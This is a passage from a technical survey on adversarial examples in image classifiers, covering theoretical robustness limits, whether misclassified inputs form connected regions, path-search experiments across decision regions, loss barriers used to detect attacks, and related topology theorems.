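Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that these sets are only hypothetical, and that perhaps no training method would produce a classifier with such errors. They show that in a simple model with two Gaussian classes, the slowest-growing error set is a half-space on the far side of one class, where the inputs are easiest to classify. A real classifier is more likely to fail near the border between the classes.

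They therefore considered only error sets whose images were about as ambiguous to people as the ones that good classifiers get wrong. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets at least 8% of clean images wrong, this lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, and the network that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked in 2024 reached about 74%, so ambiguous images explain only part of the gap between the estimated limit and the accuracy networks achieve.

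Other theorems cover all possible images, not just photographs. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit for any class that covers no more than half of the input space. For 224 by 224 pixel images, their formula implies that for at least 99% of the images in such a class, changing at most 634 of the 150,528 values is enough to alter the label. The limit also applies to how people label images. But nearly all of these images look like static, so we can't infer from the theorem how close a typical photograph is to a boundary.

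Such limits need not apply to photographs, because photographs fill so little of the input space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images in at least one class are packed into a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robust classifier does exist if the classes are packed this way and are also well separated. The separation matters because two classes could otherwise be packed into the same place.

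In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues checked how tightly classes are packed in pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as they raised the resolution from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels. The estimates are rough because they had to create most of the pictures by altering the originals. If the estimates are right, a well-known theorem by Shafahi and colleagues is useless here, because its lower limit on the chance of an adversarial error falls below zero.

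Attacks nevertheless needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolution. For the most robust network on the seed pictures, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of 5.6 between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The total l2 distance still grew, from about 1.7 to 4.6, because the number of coordinates rose 39-fold. Distances between whole pictures grow by a factor of about 6, so the errors got closer relative to those distances.

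Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the images or in the networks. According to a recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sphere theorem alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples. Some theorists study the networks instead. For instance, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies networks with random weights.

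### Errors that are close but not connected

The half-space relation and the isoperimetric inequality concern only distance, and an error set can be close to everything without being connected. For example, an error set containing 1% of noisy copies could consist of two half-spaces on opposite sides of the clean image, each containing 0.5%. Each boundary would be 2.58σ from the clean image, and everything between the two boundaries would be correctly labelled, so no path of errors would join the two half-spaces.

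Half of all noisy copies have moved at least 0.67σ towards one boundary or the other. The median noisy copy is therefore only 2.58σ − 0.67σ, or about 1.90σ, from an error, compared with 2.33σ for a single half-space. Splitting the error set has brought it closer to the typical noisy image. The table adds the example in which everything beyond a certain distance is an error:

| Error set (1% of noisy copies, CIFAR-10) | Pieces | Distance from clean image | Distance from median noisy copy |
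|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 1 | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| Two opposite half-spaces | 2 | 2.58σ | 1.90σ |
| Everything beyond a certain distance | 1 | 57.1σ | 1.65σ |

Something like the two half-spaces can occur in a real classifier. The squaring network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres learned one number for each of 500 perpendicular axes. Its prediction for a point on the inner sphere depends on a weighted average of these numbers, where each weight is the square of the point's coordinate along that axis. The network misclassifies the point when the average is above 1.

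If exactly one of the numbers is above 1, the errors form two separate patches around the opposite ends of its axis, because halfway between the ends that number has no weight and the average is not above 1. If a second number is even slightly above 1, a path can run from one end to the other through the second axis with the average above 1 all the way. The errors then form one connected region, although the error rate may hardly have changed.

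Rare errors can also be connected over long distances. In the network with two hidden layers, Gilmer and colleagues took a slice through the centre of the spheres along two directions found by their search. The outer sphere is a circle in this slice, and the network misclassified every point on it, despite making no mistakes on 20 million random points. The circle connects errors on opposite sides of the sphere, 2.6 apart.

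Even a network that matched the isoperimetric limit exactly could have a disconnected error set. If its errors filled a half-space, an extremely thin sheet of correctly classified inputs at right angles to the boundary could split them into two pieces while leaving the error rate and all distances to the nearest error practically the same. Similarly, an extremely thin tube of errors could join two opposite half-spaces of errors without noticeably changing the error rate or the typical distance to an error.

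## Searching for a path inside one predicted class

A path between two errors can show that they are connected, which error rates and distances cannot. Several groups have written programs that try to build a path between two inputs with the same predicted label, keeping that label unchanged along the way. Such a path may pass through correctly labelled inputs, so it is easier to find than a path made only of errors. However, the searches cover thousands of pairs, while Ford and colleagues' "elephant" slice covered one.

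### How the search works

The best-known search comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, which appeared in 2018 as the published version of their 2017 preprint. It starts with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that a network gives the same label, say "puma":

1. Run the network on closely spaced points along the straight line from x₁ to x₂. If every point gets the label "puma", stop.
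2. Otherwise, take the midpoint of the line. If its label is not "puma", move it by the smallest change that makes it "puma".
3. Replace the line with two straight segments that meet at this midpoint.
4. Repeat the procedure on each segment until every segment passes the check in step 1.

The result is a chain of straight segments. The second step is a targeted adversarial search. Almost any input has another input labelled "puma" close by, which makes networks easy to fool and also helps the method.

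The points in the check are 10,000 times closer together than x₁ and x₂, so they are 0.01 apart for two photographs 100 apart in l2. The closest known error to the panda in the earlier slices was 0.024 away, so the check is fine enough to detect features of about that size.

### Three kinds of pairs

Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, with 1,000 pairs of each of these kinds:

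- two random images from the validation set (labelled images kept out of training) with the same predicted label;
- a random validation image, and a picture with a different predicted label that a targeted attack had altered until it got the same one;
- a random validation image, and a random point in input space (static) altered in the same way.

The preprint reports that a path "always exists" for all three kinds, but the published version says only that the evidence "hints" at this. Fawzi and colleagues got similar results with other networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152).

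The paths had 10 anchor points on average and were about 1.0001 times as long as the straight line between their endpoints. A path of that length strays from the line by at most about 0.7% of the distance between the endpoints. If the endpoints are 100 apart, the path stays within 0.7 of the line, and on ImageNet changes smaller than 5 are almost imperceptible. The images along the path therefore look like plain blends of the two endpoints.

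The detours are needed because the straight line between two images can leave the region. In tests on GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, a random blend of two images with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time. Each blend is only one point on the line between its two images, so the line leaves the region for at least about 20% of pairs, and the true share could be much higher. Blends of five or more images usually lost the label. A decision region can therefore be connected without being convex, that is, without containing the straight line between every two of its points.

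With 1,000 successes out of 1,000, we can be about 95% confident that the search would fail for fewer than 0.3% of pairs chosen the same way. But ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so each label contributed only about one pair of each kind. The result describes decision regions in general, and any particular label could still have a few images in a separate part of its region.

### How many of the endpoints were natural errors

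Fawzi and colleagues chose the validation images by predicted label, and they note that the two images in a pair may have different true labels. Some of the images should therefore be natural errors. They do not report how many, but CaffeNet's error rate gives an estimate.

CaffeNet's accuracy on the validation set is 57.4% according to its developers' description, *bvlc reference caffenet*, and 56.7% according to OpenVINO's *caffenet* page, so its error rate is about 43%. *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization* (2016) lists a similar error rate, 42.6%, for the original AlexNet, which CaffeNet replicates.

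If the random validation images were typical, about 430 of the 1,000 pairs with an adversarial image matched it with a natural error that had the same predicted label, like the two "elephant" errors. About 430 of the pairs with altered static would also include a natural error. If errors were independent, about 180 of the pairs of validation images would contain two natural errors, and about 490 would contain one natural error and one correctly labelled image. But errors are more common under some labels than others, and both images in a pair share a predicted label, so probably more than 180 pairs contain two natural errors.

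These numbers are all inferences, but we do not need to know which pairs contained natural errors, because the search found a path for every pair. Unless the selection avoided natural errors, CaffeNet's natural errors are not generally cut off from the rest of the region for the label they wrongly get.

It is less certain that these paths consist only of errors. Suppose the natural error is a lynx labelled "puma" and the adversarial image is an altered car with the same label. The images on the path blend a lynx and a car, so "puma" is probably wrong for all of them, as "elephant" probably was in Ford and colleagues' slice. But if one end is a real puma, the path must pass from correct labels to wrong ones. Fawzi and colleagues did not sort their pairs this way or ask people what the images along the paths showed.

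### Later searches

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) searched only along straight lines between real images and never moved a point to correct its label. They trained a 12-layer network to tell CIFAR-10's ships from its airplanes, using 200 wavelet coefficients that summarise each image instead of its pixels. The network classified 84% of test images correctly. They then drew a line between every pair of correctly classified test ships, and 89% of the lines stayed entirely in the "ship" region.

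The other 11% of pairs were still connected by paths through other ships. Every ship had direct connections to at least 220 others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the region is star-shaped, which would mean that at least one point can be joined to every other point by a straight line without leaving the region. Their numbers show only that the ships are connected, which is a weaker property.

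This study left out every misclassified image, so it provides no evidence about errors. The same method could easily include those images. If the network was about equally accurate on both classes, it labelled roughly 160 of the 1,000 test airplanes "ship", and one could check whether these airplanes are connected to one another by lines that stay in the "ship" region.

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, looked at 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, each pair from one class. For 19 pairs, the predicted class stayed the same along the straight line between the two images. For the other six they used the nudged elastic band method, which treats the path as a chain of points joined by springs. It moves each point to make the network more confident in the chosen class, while the springs keep the points spread out. This method found a bent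 path within the class for all six pairs. Gu and Borovykh list whether misclassified points are connected as a question for further experiments.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, used Fawzi and colleagues' search on six ImageNet networks, including three newer designs. For each of the 1,000 labels, they took four images that a network gave that label and joined them in a loop, which required four paths per loop, or 24,000 in all. The study mainly tests whether such loops can be filled in, but it also shows that the path search works on networks other than CaffeNet. Like Fawzi and colleagues, they chose images by predicted label, so natural errors should be among them. ResNet-50, one of the six, usually has an error rate of about 25%, so roughly one of the four images in each of its loops would be a natural error.

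*MoCo-EA* (2026) comes closer to the question about errors than those studies, which all searched inside one decision region. It tests whether the changes along a path between two successful adversarial changes also succeed. On ImageNet, straight paths had a success rate of only about 12% to 37%, while optimised curved paths remained adversarial. The test used only 25 cases per setting and no natural errors.

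### Barriers between real and adversarial images

Vrabel and colleagues required more than a constant label along a path. They counted a path as a connection only if the loss for one class stayed below 0.001. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives that class, so p had to stay above 99.9%.

They worked mostly with GoogLeNet and started from two photographs, A and C, of the same class. They computed the loss at 1,000 points on the line between the photographs, then adjusted the point with the highest loss, B, to lower its loss. They allowed only changes perpendicular to the line and penalised large ones. The adjusted point, B′, looked almost identical to B. The path from A to B′ to C, which has a single corner, then met the condition.

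A path to an adversarial image needed more corners. Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet labelled it "golf ball", and looked for a path to it from a photograph of a golf ball. After one correction, the loss still rose far above 0.001 on both segments. Applying the same correction to each segment separately removed these barriers, so the real and adversarial images were connected even under the stricter condition.

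To see whether this difference was general, they compared the loss along straight lines for 5,000 pairs of each kind, five for each ImageNet class:

| Loss on the straight line | Two real images | Real and adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest value, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Rise above the worse endpoint, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Rise above the worse endpoint, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

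At a loss of 5.99, the network gives the class a probability of 0.25%, so some other label almost certainly has a higher one. The typical straight line from a real image to an adversarial one therefore leaves the decision region. At a loss of 1.79, the probability is 17%, which can still be the highest among 1,000 classes. A straight line that leaves the region is compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' nearly straight paths, because moving a tiny distance off the line can be enough to avoid the high loss.

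Vrabel and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie closer to the edge of the set of inputs that the network assigns to the class with near certainty, because they started out as images of another class. But the pairs they compare differ in content as well as in whether an image was attacked. The real pairs show two golf balls, for example, while the other pairs show a golf ball and an altered revolver. Either difference could explain the higher barrier.

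Natural errors would help to separate these explanations. One could take unaltered photographs of other objects that GoogLeNet labels "golf ball" and measure the barrier between each of them and a real golf ball. If the barrier were as high as it is for adversarial images, the content of the images would probably be responsible for it. If it were as low as it is between two real golf balls, natural and adversarial errors would be connected to the class in clearly different ways. Vrabel and colleagues do not report this measurement.

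Some of their real images may well have been natural errors, since the mean loss at the worse endpoint of a real pair was 2.27 − 1.00 = 1.27, which is high for a correctly classified image. But they measured the loss for both images' true class, so these pairs would show how a misclassified golf ball connects to other golf balls, not to the class it is mistaken for.

### A detector based on the barriers

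Vrabel and colleagues used the barriers to detect attacks. For each new image, their detector records the loss along the straight line to a stored reference image for the predicted label. It appends the network's scores for all classes, sorted by size, and compares the result with examples from clean and attacked images.

They tested the detector on a VGG-16 network against five attacks. FGSM takes one step that raises the loss for the correct class, while BIM and PGD take many small ones. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. For each attack, the table compares the detector's accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of five other detectors.

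| Attack | CIFAR-10, barrier detector | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, barrier detector | CIFAR-100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| BIM | 95.2 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 97.1 |
| PGD | 91.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

Vrabel and colleagues write that their method beats the others on DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner. This is true in three of the four cases, but not for DeepFool on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). They say the results are weaker on FGSM, BIM and PGD because these attacks only push the image away from the correct class, not towards a particular wrong one, and so produce a less distinct barrier. This explanation fits the FGSM results, but on CIFAR-10 the detector caught BIM more often than either of the attacks that aim for a particular wrong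 class.

They did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works, though they acknowledge that such attacks could defeat it. They say they left the test for later because the current version is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot simply follow its gradient.

### Blind spots

An attacker would not necessarily have to differentiate the detector. It would be enough to find a misclassified image with no barrier between it and the reference image, and a method for finding very similar images already existed. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, start from one picture, such as a goose, and move towards another, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network confident that it sees a goose. Each step has three parts:

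1. Take the direction from the current image to the terrier, and remove the part of it that runs along the gradient of the loss. To a first approximation, moving in the direction that is left does not change the network's confidence in "goose".
2. Move a short way in that direction, and add a small change that raises the confidence, to make up for the curvature of the network's output.
3. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below its starting value.

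The final image looks like the terrier, but the network still labels it "goose" with high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such images blind spots. The straight line from the goose to the blind spot also keeps a high confidence nearly all the way, even though the program reached it by a different route. They measured this for about 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with five targets each, on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks (DeiT-S is a vision transformer):

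| Network | Confidence at the starting picture | Average confidence on the lines | Typical pixel difference from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.046 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, a pixel difference of 0.008 is an l2 distance of about 3.1 on a 224-by-224-pixel image, so the blind spot is about as hard to tell from the terrier as an ordinary adversarial image would be. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues made ordinary adversarial images for 1,000 pairs and drew straight lines from them to real images of the predicted class, the median confidence fell to nearly zero along the way.

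Two pictures of a terrier, both wrongly labelled "goose", can therefore differ in whether the loss stays low along a straight line to a picture of a real goose. Since a difference in content does not have to produce a barrier, it is somewhat less likely that content alone explains Vrabel and colleagues' result. An attacker who knew the reference image for "goose" might also evade their detector by starting the blind-spot search from that image, because the loss along the line would then stay low. Neither group tried this, so we do not know how often it would work.

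A path between two blind spots can also keep one label but leave the error set. The network labels both a terrier and a meerkat "goose", and a straight line connects each to the picture of a real goose. The path through that picture keeps the label "goose" throughout, but the label is correct at the real goose. A more direct path might avoid the real goose. However, in the triangle between a starting picture and two of its blind spots, the ordinary ResNet-50's average confidence was only 0.56, so the region has sizeable gaps there.

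### What a found path and a failed search prove

If the search finds a path and the label does not change between the sampled points, the two ends of the path are in the same connected component of the decision region. Fawzi and colleagues note that their check is not a formal certificate, but they consider it conservative. Swaminathan and Akgün tested their procedure on an artificial region with a hole and found that it did not detect the hole when the hole's radius was at most half the chosen resolution.

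A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change with distance, can be used to show that the label stays the same between sampled points. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend using it to decide how finely to sample a line. Suppose the score for "puma" exceeds every other score by at least m₁ at one sampled point and m₂ at the next, and that no lead can shrink by more than K per unit of distance. The label then cannot change between the two points if they are less than (m₁ + m₂)/K apart. A small enough K is hard to find because the simplest method, multiplying together limits for the individual layers, tends to give a very large number for a deep network.

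A failed search proves much less than a successful one, because it may have tried the wrong routes or stopped too early. Fawzi and colleagues' procedure has no stopping rule, so if the two inputs were in separate components, it would keep dividing segments until someone stopped it. When a search for a way to fill a loop reaches its limit, Swaminathan and Akgün treat the result as unresolved, not as evidence that no filling exists, and the same caution applies to paths.

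Proving that two errors are disconnected requires finding a barrier that completely separates them and showing that the network classifies every input on it correctly. Checking a sample of those inputs is not enough, because a path could cross the barrier at a misclassified input outside the sample.

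## Whether connected class regions imply connected errors

Path searches test one pair of inputs at a time, whereas a theorem could cover every pair. Such a theorem exists for one family of networks, but it is about decision regions rather than errors. A connected decision region can still contain disconnected errors, as the upside-down T does in the three-class example.

### The width theorem

Each layer of a simple network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through an activation function. The width of a layer is the number of values it outputs. Nguyen and colleagues proved that every decision region is connected if a network meets these conditions:

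- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, and the first is no wider than the input.
- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which here means that none of the layer's weighted sums can be computed from the others.
- The activation function is continuous, always increasing, and takes every real value.

The leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, meets the last condition.

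The proof works backwards from the output:

1. In the last hidden layer, the label is "cat" wherever the score for "cat" beats every other score. Each comparison cuts out a half-space. The points that satisfy all the comparisons form a convex set, which is connected.
2. Undo the activation function. Because it is continuous, always increasing and takes every value, its inverse is continuous too. The inverse can stretch or squeeze the set but cannot tear it.
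3. Undo the weights. A full-rank layer with no more outputs than inputs can produce every possible output. If the layer narrows, each output comes from a whole line, plane or larger flat set of inputs, and these flat sets are all parallel. The result is a copy of the connected set, extended along those directions, so it is still connected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until only the input is left.

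Step 3 fails if a layer is even one unit wider than the layer before it. The wider layer's outputs then fill only a flat slice of a larger space, and a connected set can intersect that slice in two separate pieces, like the horseshoe. Nguyen and colleagues trained small leaky-ReLU networks on points in a plane, where one class lay in several separate patches. The region for that class was connected with two hidden units and disconnected with three.

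Image networks usually break the width condition in their first layer. For example, the CIFAR-100 network that Swaminathan and Akgün trained turns 3,072 input values into 65,536. Many networks also use the ordinary ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a ReLU network with two inputs and two units per layer that meets the other conditions but has a disconnected region, with one piece below x₂ = 1 and the other above x₂ = 4.

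In *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020) studied networks that reconstruct their own input. They proved a version of step 2 that allows the activation function to be flat in places as long as it takes every real value. If we use their version in the proof above, the problem with ReLU is that it has no negative outputs, not that it is flat for half of its inputs.

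The rank condition matters much less, because a trained weight matrix is very unlikely to lose rank by accident. But the theorem cannot explain the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found, because it does not cover CaffeNet, which uses ReLU and has layers wider than its input. A wide network can have disconnected regions, and the theorem does not determine whether a particular network does.

### Errors that a connected region forces

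When a class consists of separate groups of images, a connected decision region must contain errors. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this by rotating a single handwritten 1 from MNIST to make two classes. The "red" class contained rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, and the "blue" class contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees to the left or right. They trained a network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units until it made no mistakes on the training images. The network met the theorem's conditions, so its "blue" region had to be connected.

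A path inside that region therefore joins left-leaning 1s to right-leaning 1s, and somewhere between them it must cross inputs that are not truly blue. Nguyen and colleagues found such a path through an upright 1 that they had altered until the network called it "blue". They checked 10,000 points on each of the path's two straight segments, and the network confidently classified them all as "blue", even though many of the images looked like upright 1s.

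This part of the path is an unbroken run of errors, and it exists because the region is connected. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a network needs a layer wider than its input to avoid such paths. However, the networks Fawzi and colleagues searched had wide layers and still had paths, so width alone does not prevent them. The theorem also does not show that two separate runs of errors join.

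### Narrow networks with ReLU

A weaker result holds for ReLU networks. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every piece of a decision region extends to infinity, though a region can still have several pieces. This is partly because a bounded shape with flat sides needs at least one more side than the space has dimensions, as a triangle in the plane needs three, and a network this narrow compares too few scores to produce that many sides. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) derives the result for ReLU in another way.

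Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks to tell an inner sphere from an outer one in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. The region for the inner sphere has to be bounded, and only networks wider than the input ever reached 100% accuracy. But on MNIST and two similar datasets, networks much narrower than the input fitted every training image, so real image classes apparently do not require a bounded region.

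In a network this narrow, an adversarial error cannot lie in a small closed pocket of its label. This restriction is weaker within the range of valid pixel values, because a piece that extends to infinity only has to reach the edge of that range. An image is on the edge if any coordinate is exactly 0 or 1, as in many photographs. Beise and colleagues also give an example of a region that is in separate pieces within a bounded square.

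A region can appear in more pieces on a lower-dimensional cut than in the full input space. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, counted the pieces along straight lines between CIFAR-10 training images. Networks with more pieces had a larger gap between their training and test errors, with a correlation of 0.98 within each of three network designs. A network that makes more natural errors therefore tends to have regions split into more pieces along these lines, even if each region is connected in the full space.

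### Percolation in high dimensions

Vrabel and colleagues suggest that class regions are connected mainly because input space has so many dimensions. Their argument uses percolation theory, in which each cell of a large grid is filled at random with probability p. In a two-dimensional square grid, filled cells form chains that cross the whole grid only if p is above about 0.59. In a grid with many dimensions, each cell has far more neighbours, so a much smaller p is enough.

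Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the network's output hardly changes within any of them. They group the cubes by output into narrow, overlapping ranges. Suppose that 1% of cubes fall in a given range, independently of one another. In two dimensions, most of these cubes would touch no other cube in that range. In CIFAR-10's input space, each cube shares a face with 6,144 others, and about 61 of those would be in the same range. Almost all cubes in that range would then form one connected cluster.

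They conjecture that two random inputs with similar outputs are almost always connected in an untrained network, and that the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They call it a conjecture because the independence assumption is unrealistic. The assumption also conflicts with the first step of the argument, which says that the output hardly changes within a cube. If so, the output cannot change much between neighbouring cubes either, so their outputs are not independent.

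This similarity between neighbours plausibly makes connections more likely in many networks, as Vrabel and colleagues expect, but it does not do so in general. Suppose that the output depends on only one coordinate and is high when that coordinate is near 0.2 or 0.8. Nearby inputs then have very similar outputs, but the inputs with high outputs form two parallel slabs, which stay separate however many coordinates are added. A random network mixes all its coordinates, so its high-output regions may be more likely to connect, but a proof would have to show this.

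The experimental support is limited too. Vrabel and colleagues generated two inputs that an untrained ResNet-18 assigned to the same class with near certainty, and joined them by a path of four straight segments on which the loss stayed below 0.001. They could not generate such inputs for an untrained GoogLeNet. For trained networks, they only speculate that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs.

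### Filling loops

A connected region can have a hole, as a ring does. A loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Swaminathan and Akgün tested for this property by trying to fill loops with surfaces on which the label never changes.

Their program blended the four same-label images in each loop to form a surface spanning the loop, then checked the label at a grid of points on it. If a patch of the surface failed this check, the program divided it into four smaller patches and slightly altered any new interior corner with the wrong label. It repeated this up to 14 times, and classed the loop as unresolved if any patch still failed.

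The program filled all 6,000 loops in the six trained ImageNet networks and all 2,000 in two trained CIFAR-100 networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in two untrained CIFAR-100 networks. An untrained network gave every test image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün had first subtracted each class's average score to get different labels. This adjustment changes the regions, so training alone may not explain the difference.

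The program appears to have found the four paths that make up each of the 1,520 loops. If so, paths within a label are easy to find in these networks even without training, which fits the percolation conjecture. The 643 unresolved loops do not prove that holes exist.

The control was an artificial region with a hole, shaped like a ring in two coordinates, with the other 3,070 free to vary. The program correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole and immediately filled one that did not go around it. At the standard resolution of half a grey level per pixel, it detected holes with a radius of at least half a grey level but missed those with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less.

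This resolution is coarse compared with adversarial changes. On ImageNet, half a grey level in every coordinate is an l2 distance of about 0.76, while the panda's nearest known error was 0.024 away. The program accepts a patch smaller than the resolution if its four corners have the right label, without checking inside it. When Swaminathan and Akgün examined two finished surfaces more closely, 6 of 8,450 points had a different label, all inside such patches. At other resolutions, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the program could not restore the right label at some point on the surface. The surfaces can also pass through points with pixel values outside the valid range.

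If decision regions have no holes, correctly labelled inputs can separate errors more easily. One cut across a ring leaves it in one piece, because a path can go around the other way, but a cut across a disc from edge to edge always splits it in two. Likewise, in a region without holes, an unbroken wall of correct inputs from edge to edge always separates the errors on its two sides.

### When correct inputs are too thin to separate errors

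Let D be the set of inputs that a network labels "elephant", and let C be the inputs in D that really show an elephant. The errors labelled "elephant" are the rest of D. Whether they are connected depends on the shape of C. A theorem from topology helps here, although applying it to classifiers is an inference, not a published finding.

A set with one dimension fewer than the space around it can divide that space, as a sheet from wall to wall and floor to ceiling divides the air in a room. A thread stretched across the room has two dimensions fewer than the room and does not divide it. *Alexandroff type manifolds and homology manifolds* (2013) states the general result, which Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved. Removing a set with at least two dimensions fewer than the space never separates two of the remaining points of an open, connected region. If the removed set is also closed, meaning that it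 contains every point its members approach, an ordinary path joins the two points.

In CIFAR-10's input space, C would therefore need at least 3,071 dimensions to split the errors into separate regions. The set of elephant photographs probably has far fewer, if natural images lie on a thin data manifold. In that case, if D is connected, and C contains only such photographs and is closed within D, the errors in D are connected too.

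For example, suppose C contains one photograph of an elephant at every brightness from half to full. These images form a line segment in input space. Let P and Q be two errors on opposite sides of the photograph, so that the straight line between them passes through it. We can shift the midpoint of that line slightly, in a direction that is neither along the line nor a change in brightness. The path from P through the shifted midpoint to Q then misses every image in C. If the rest of the original line was labelled "elephant", a small enough shift keeps that label along the whole new path.

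The weakness of this example is that it counts the shifted midpoint as an error, even though the network labels it "elephant" and nobody could see how it differs from the photograph. The argument works only if the exact photographs are the only elephants and any other image labelled "elephant" is an error, which nobody would accept. Song and colleagues' convention avoids this by giving unrealistic images no true label. But then every error is a realistic image and lies within the thin set, so the theorem about what remains outside that set no longer helps.

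### When every recognisable version counts

A more sensible C includes every altered version of a photograph in which people still recognise an elephant. Small changes in any direction leave the elephant recognisable, so this set has as many dimensions as the input space. It can therefore form a wall between other parts of the space, but it does not have to.

Suppose that D is a straight tube, 100 long, with a photograph of an elephant at its centre, and that people recognise the elephant in every version within an l2 distance of 5, a cautious limit for ImageNet, and in no others. The network labels the recognisable versions correctly, and everything else in D is an error. If the tube has a radius of 2, the recognisable versions fill its whole width for about 4.6 on either side of the centre, so they separate the errors at one end from those at the other. If the radius is 10, the errors are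 connected, because a path can go around the recognisable versions, for example by passing the photograph at a distance of 7. Both results hold in two or more dimensions.

Real regions resemble one tube in some directions and the other tube in others. Paiton and colleagues found that an ordinary network's boundary is so close to a typical CIFAR-10 image in each of about 50 perpendicular directions that crossing it makes no noticeable change to the image. In those directions, the correct inputs reach the edge of the region and leave no room for a path around them. But in most directions the region extends much farther. A classifier can correctly label 99% of an image's noisy copies even when they are 24 times as far from the image as its nearest error. If the region continues until the elephant disappears into static, a path could go around the elephant in those directions.

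Such a detour is a path of errors only if static labelled "elephant" counts as an error. If it does, the paths Fawzi and colleagues found from photographs to slightly altered static suggest how errors with the same label could be connected.

Suppose the network labels a photograph of a lynx "puma". The path from this photograph to static is almost straight, so the images along it show a lynx fading into noise. The network labels all of them "puma", though none shows a puma. If a similar path leads from an altered photograph of a car, also labelled "puma", to the same static, the two paths together connect a natural error to an adversarial one without passing through an image of a real puma. Fawzi and colleagues did not test pairs of adversarial images and static, but their search connected adversarial images to photographs just as reliably.

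If static does not count as an error, every image on the path must show something recognisable other than a puma. A direct blend of the lynx and the car might qualify if we accept double exposures as recognisable. If we do not, we can infer almost nothing from a connected "puma" region about whether its errors are connected.

### Errors with different labels

When the wrong label may change along the path, we don't need to know whether any decision region is connected. The set of all valid images is a box, so it is connected. If the correctly labelled inputs form a closed set whose dimension is at least two lower than the box's, the set stays connected after we remove them. The example with the line of elephant photographs works in the same way, except that the shifted midpoint may now get any label.

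This conclusion follows from counting every input except exact photographs as an error. It would hold for any classifier, including one that labelled every photograph correctly, so it cannot be evidence about how a particular network fails.

If recognisable versions of a photograph also count as correct, they can enclose an error. Suppose a network correctly classifies every input within distance 5 of a photograph, except those in a ball of radius 0.1 centred at distance 1 from it. Correct inputs surround the ball, so no path of errors leads out of it, even if the path can pass through any wrong label. If the ball were the tip of a cone of errors that widened outwards past distance 5, a path could leave through the cone. The averaging experiment by Ford and colleagues fits a cone better than an isolated ball, because the network became more confident in the wrong label farther from the clean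 image, but they followed that direction for only another 0.07.

Whether static counts as an error again makes a large difference. A straight line between two images of static passes only through more static, at lower contrast. If static counts, all errors that can reach it through other errors are therefore connected to one another, whatever their labels, and only pockets of errors cut off from static would remain separate. If static does not count, a path from the lynx to the car has to stay among recognisable images, but it can still switch between wrong labels.

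## How much of the input space around an image is misclassified

Errors can connect more easily if they fill broad regions around an image than if they sit in small, scattered pockets. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about which is the case. One 2026 study counted the directions in which an image has errors nearby, and another estimated how widely the inputs that a network confidently gives the same label are spread through the input space.

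### Pockets or broad regions

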